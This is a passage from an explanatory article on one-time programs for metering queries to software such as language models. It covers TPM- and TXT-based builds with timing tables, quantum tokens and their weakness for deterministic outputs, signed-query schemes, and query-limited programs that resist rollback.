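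Goldwasser and colleagues knew that size was their design's main drawback. They compared it with an older proposal for a fully shielded processor that decrypts and runs the whole program. With a counter added, such a processor could also limit the number of uses, and the program would stay small. They rejected it as too complicated, too expensive and too exposed to physical attack. Enclaves have since made something similar affordable, though the cheap attacks on server memory suggest that the worry about physical attack was justified.

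### A one-time program in a $500 computer

One-time memories never became a product. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, suggests that nobody uses one-time programs because "the hardware required by scientists does not actually exist".

In *One-Time Programs made Practical*, Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2019) built one-time programs from parts already on sale. They used a TPM chip and Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which suspends everything else on the computer while one protected program runs. They preferred TXT to SGX because other software can run alongside an SGX enclave and spy on it. The vendor prepares a whole computer and sends it to the customer. A suitable computer cost $499.95 in 2018.

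Zhao and colleagues use the example of a genetic test for breast cancer risk. The customer does not want to send their genome to the company, and the company does not want the customer to learn how the test works or use it on other people. The researchers built two versions.

In the first, the whole test runs under TXT. The TPM stores a flag that only the genuine program can read or change. The program checks the flag, marks it as used and then runs the test. If the computer crashes halfway through, the customer gets no result and can't run the test again.

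The second version uses a garbled circuit, and TXT replaces the one-time memories. The protected program checks the flag and gives the customer one key from each pair. The customer then restarts the computer normally and evaluates the circuit without any protection. The TPM takes about half a second per operation, so sealing a gigabyte of keys would have taken about 1,000 hours. Zhao and colleagues therefore encrypted the keys with a single master key and sealed only the master key.

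They also timed both versions with 100 times as much vendor data and a smaller customer file.

| Vendor's data | Customer's data | Version | Vendor's preparation | Customer's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 880 bits (the genetic test) | 22.4 million bits | Whole program under TXT | 5.6 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 880 bits (the genetic test) | 22.4 million bits | Garbled circuit | 8 minutes | 57 minutes |
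| 88,000 bits | 224,000 bits | Whole program under TXT | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 88,000 bits | 224,000 bits | Garbled circuit | 8 seconds | 35 seconds |

The genetic test only looks up 22 entries in a list and adds some numbers. Even so, the garbled circuit took about 100 times as long to run and needed more than 60 GB of memory, so the researchers had to move part of the test to a server.

In the lower half of the table, where the vendor has a lot of data and the questions are short, as with a language model, the first version was slower than garbled circuits only because it unsealed the vendor's 2,200 records one by one, at 0.4 seconds each, to keep as little as possible in memory. Zhao and colleagues point out that it could use a master key too. It would then be the better choice for any sizeable model, since a garbled circuit grows with every multiplication in the model.

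Both versions require trust in Intel and the maker of the TPM. They are designed for a customer who may copy the disk and tap the pins on the motherboard, but cannot read secrets out of a chip or replace components. TXT does not encrypt the computer's memory, so Zhao and colleagues recommend machines with memory soldered in place, which a customer cannot chill, remove and read elsewhere. The garbled circuit shortens the time during which TXT's protection is needed, but does not reduce the damage if that protection fails. A customer who resets the flag can collect both keys of every pair and run the program on any input.

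Using a $500 computer for each query makes no sense when Google used to charge $0.0015 per query. A developer could replace the flag with a counter to allow 1,000 runs, but this would be much like using an enclave with a monotonic counter, and each run would also take over the customer's whole computer.

### Why a predictable answer leaves a quantum token intact

Quantum physics seems to avoid the copying argument, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. A developer might therefore hide the program in such a state, called a quantum token, and rely on the customer's use of the token to destroy it.

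Broadbent and colleagues showed that this fails for any program that always gives the same answer to the same input, apart from trivial ones like the secret sum. Measuring a quantum state disturbs it only if the result was uncertain. For example, a photon that is sure to pass through a polarising filter comes out unchanged, while one with an even chance of passing comes out altered. If a customer uses a token to classify a photograph that the model always labels "cat", reading the label leaves the state unchanged. A quantum computer can reverse the steps before the measurement, so the customer can run the calculation backwards, recover the original token and use it on another photograph.

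Roehsner (2017), in *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs*, avoids this result by allowing programs to sometimes give a wrong answer. These programs need equipment comparable to that used for quantum key distribution, an existing method of sharing encryption keys. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC_0 Adversaries* (2025) instead assumes that the attacker has a very limited quantum computer.

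### Signing the question with a token

Generative models usually choose their words partly at random, so measuring their output can disturb the quantum state used to produce it. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2025) uses this to let a developer sell single queries. The customer receives a quantum token that can sign one question, along with an obfuscated program that contains the model and answers only signed questions. Obfuscation scrambles the program so thoroughly that the customer can run it but learn nothing from its code.

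To sign a single bit, the token relies on two secret sets of bit strings. A toy version could use strings of four bits:

- Strings that end in 00 sign a 0: 1000, 0100 and 1100.
- Strings that begin with 00 sign a 1: 0010, 0001 and 0011.

The token is a quantum combination of all the strings in the first set (plus 0000, which is in both sets and is rejected by the program). Measuring it directly gives the customer a random string from the first set, while measuring it in a second, incompatible way gives one from the second set. Either measurement destroys the combination, so the customer gets only one string. Real tokens use strings that are too long to guess, and a longer message needs one token per bit.

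A query then takes three steps:

1. The customer signs the question with the token.
2. The obfuscated program checks the signature and stops if it is invalid.
3. The program hashes the question together with the signature, and uses the result as the random numbers for choosing the model's words.

If the customer enters the same question and signature again, the hash and the answer will be the same. A different signature on the same question would produce a new answer, so the token must also prevent the customer from making two different signatures for one question. A reviewer pointed out that an earlier version of the paper overlooked this.

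The third step also makes the answer depend on the signature, because each possible signature leads to different random numbers and usually to a different answer. When the customer reads the answer, they have in effect measured the signature too, and they can't run the calculation backwards to recover the token.

The quantum part does not depend on the model, so a token for a language model is no larger than a token for a program that rolls dice. An honest customer needs quantum equipment only to store and measure the token, and can do the rest on an ordinary computer.

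### How random the answers must be

The proof works only if every question has many possible answers, none of them very likely. Gunn and Movassagh measure this with min-entropy, which is −log₂ *p* bits when the most likely answer has probability *p*.

| How the model answers | Chance of the likeliest answer | Min-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| It always picks its likeliest word | 100% | 0 bits |
| One word, almost certain | 99% | 0.01 bits |
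| Yes or no, evenly balanced | 50% | 1 bit |
| 100 words, each with at most a 50% chance | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | At least 100 bits |

A cheater's advantage is at most about *q*³ / 2^τ, where *q* is the number of times they run the obfuscated program and τ is the min-entropy in bits. For a million runs and 100 bits, this is about one in a trillion. For the same number of runs and 50 bits, the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee.

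Developers often set a language model to pick the most likely word every time, because this makes the results repeatable. The model's output then has no min-entropy, so a customer with a powerful enough quantum computer could use one token for any number of questions. Short factual questions offer almost as little protection even when the model chooses words at random, because almost every run gives the same answer.

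A developer could meet the condition in the proof by adding a long random number to each answer, but this would not stop a determined cheat. The proof assumes that somebody measures the whole output, whereas a cheat could measure only the predictable part, leave the random number unmeasured and run the calculation backwards as before. They could do the same with a real model by asking for a yes or no followed by a poem, and measuring only the first word.

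In *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same construction and examined this problem in more depth. They prove that high min-entropy is not always enough by describing a program whose answers look very random but whose token reveals the whole program. They also use a different definition of security, which lets the customer run the program as often as they like, provided they undo each run before trying another question, and counts only "effective" queries that leave a lasting trace. This definition accurately describes what a token can enforce, but a seller would charge for every answer the customer learns, including those that leave no trace.

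These attacks are a distant threat because the attacker needs a quantum computer that can run the entire model and then reverse the calculation. An honest customer only needs to measure a token. Anyone limited to an ordinary computer has to measure the token first and then gets one answer, however predictable the model is.

### One token for a thousand queries

Gunn and Movassagh's scheme needs 1,000 tokens for a package of 1,000 queries. It also has no memory between queries, so it suits separate questions better than a conversation. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a program that records its own state, such as the number of queries left or the conversation so far.

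The program stores this state on the customer's ordinary disk, in an encrypted and signed file. Each file names the serial number of one quantum token and works only with that token. The customer makes the tokens on their own quantum device. To ask a question, they make the next token and use the current one to sign the question, the file and the next token's serial number. The program checks the signatures, answers and returns a new signed file that names the next token. (Real serial numbers are long random strings, but small numbers are easier to follow.)

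| Moment | Signed file | Token it needs |
|---|---|---|
| After purchase | 1,000 queries left | 1 |
| After the first query | 999 queries left | 2 |
| After the 100th query | 900 queries left | 101 |

Tokens that can each sign only one question prevent rollback attacks. If the customer restores a backup made with 900 queries left, the old file still has a valid signature, but it needs token 101, which the customer has already used and could not have backed up. Cloning the program fails for the same reason, since both copies would need token 101. The customer also cannot return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different question, which Liu and colleagues call forking.

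Since customers make their own tokens, they might try to make two with the same serial number. The design prevents this with one-shot signatures, a kind of token that even its maker cannot duplicate.

The size of the seller's starting token and the work of creating it both grow only polylogarithmically with the number of queries, which means in proportion to some power of that number's logarithm. If that power were 2, going from 1,000 queries to a million would make the token about four times as large, instead of 1,000 times.

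Customers can also move their remaining queries to a new laptop using ordinary messages. The new laptop makes a token and sends its serial number. The old laptop spends its current token to sign the balance over to that number, and can then do nothing more. But a customer with only one working token at a time could lose all their remaining queries if that token decayed, whereas a customer with 1,000 separate tokens would lose only one query if one of them decayed.

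### Paying afterwards

Liu and colleagues also describe a pay-per-use version, in which the program adds up the cost as the customer uses it. To pay, the customer switches the program to a mode that outputs the total with a signature, and the seller checks both. The program then stops permanently, so the customer cannot report 300 queries and go on to make another 500.

The customer cannot roll this program back, so the seller can trust the total even though nobody else saw the queries. The customer may still never report the total. To deal with that, the seller could also build in a spending limit and collect a deposit of the same amount.

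The total counts only effective queries, so predictable answers are again a problem. A customer who can read an answer and then undo the query owes nothing for it.

### From the proofs to a real model

Liu and colleagues prove their results in the classical oracle model, which assumes that customers can query the signature-checking program in any way they like, including with quantum states, but cannot look inside it. Gunn and Movassagh make a similar assumption. On a real laptop, the customer can read every byte of the program.

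The developer would have to replace the sealed box with obfuscated code. Gupte and colleagues prove, under common cryptographic assumptions, that this cannot work for every program. Their counterexample is rather contrived, however, and they manage without the sealed box for a few cryptographic tasks, such as producing signatures. Liu and colleagues leave replacing the box in query-limited programs to future work.

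Speed is a more immediate obstacle. A language model that normally answers in half a minute would take between eight hours and five weeks with the slowdown that Cheng and colleagues estimated for protection by encryption alone. Obfuscation strong enough for these tokens would probably be even slower.

The tokens also require equipment that no customer has. If each bit needed a string of 256 quantum bits (qubits), and the customer signed a 256-bit hash of the question, one query would use about 65,000 qubits. A prepaid package of 1,000 separate tokens would need 1,000 times as many, and the tokens would have to survive until the customer used them. Gunn and Movassagh hope for an early demonstration on a small, noisy device, which seems possible because a smaller token still works but is less secure. Customers would also need a way to receive the tokens. A seller without quantum equipment could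 in theory create them on the customer's device through ordinary messages, but Gunn and Movassagh consider that method too complex for the near future.

An enclave could replace the obfuscated program. It would run the model at a reasonable speed and accept only ordinary, non-quantum data, so the customer would have to measure the token before asking the question. Nobody could then run the computation backwards, and even a model that always picks its most likely word would be safe. *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (2025) relies on a similar restriction to build one-time programs that last without long-term quantum storage. Liu and colleagues object that enforcing the restriction requires trusting extra hardware. A seller who already trusts the customer's enclave could replace the token with a monotonic counter, which would also enforce the usage limit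 and is available in ordinary PCs.
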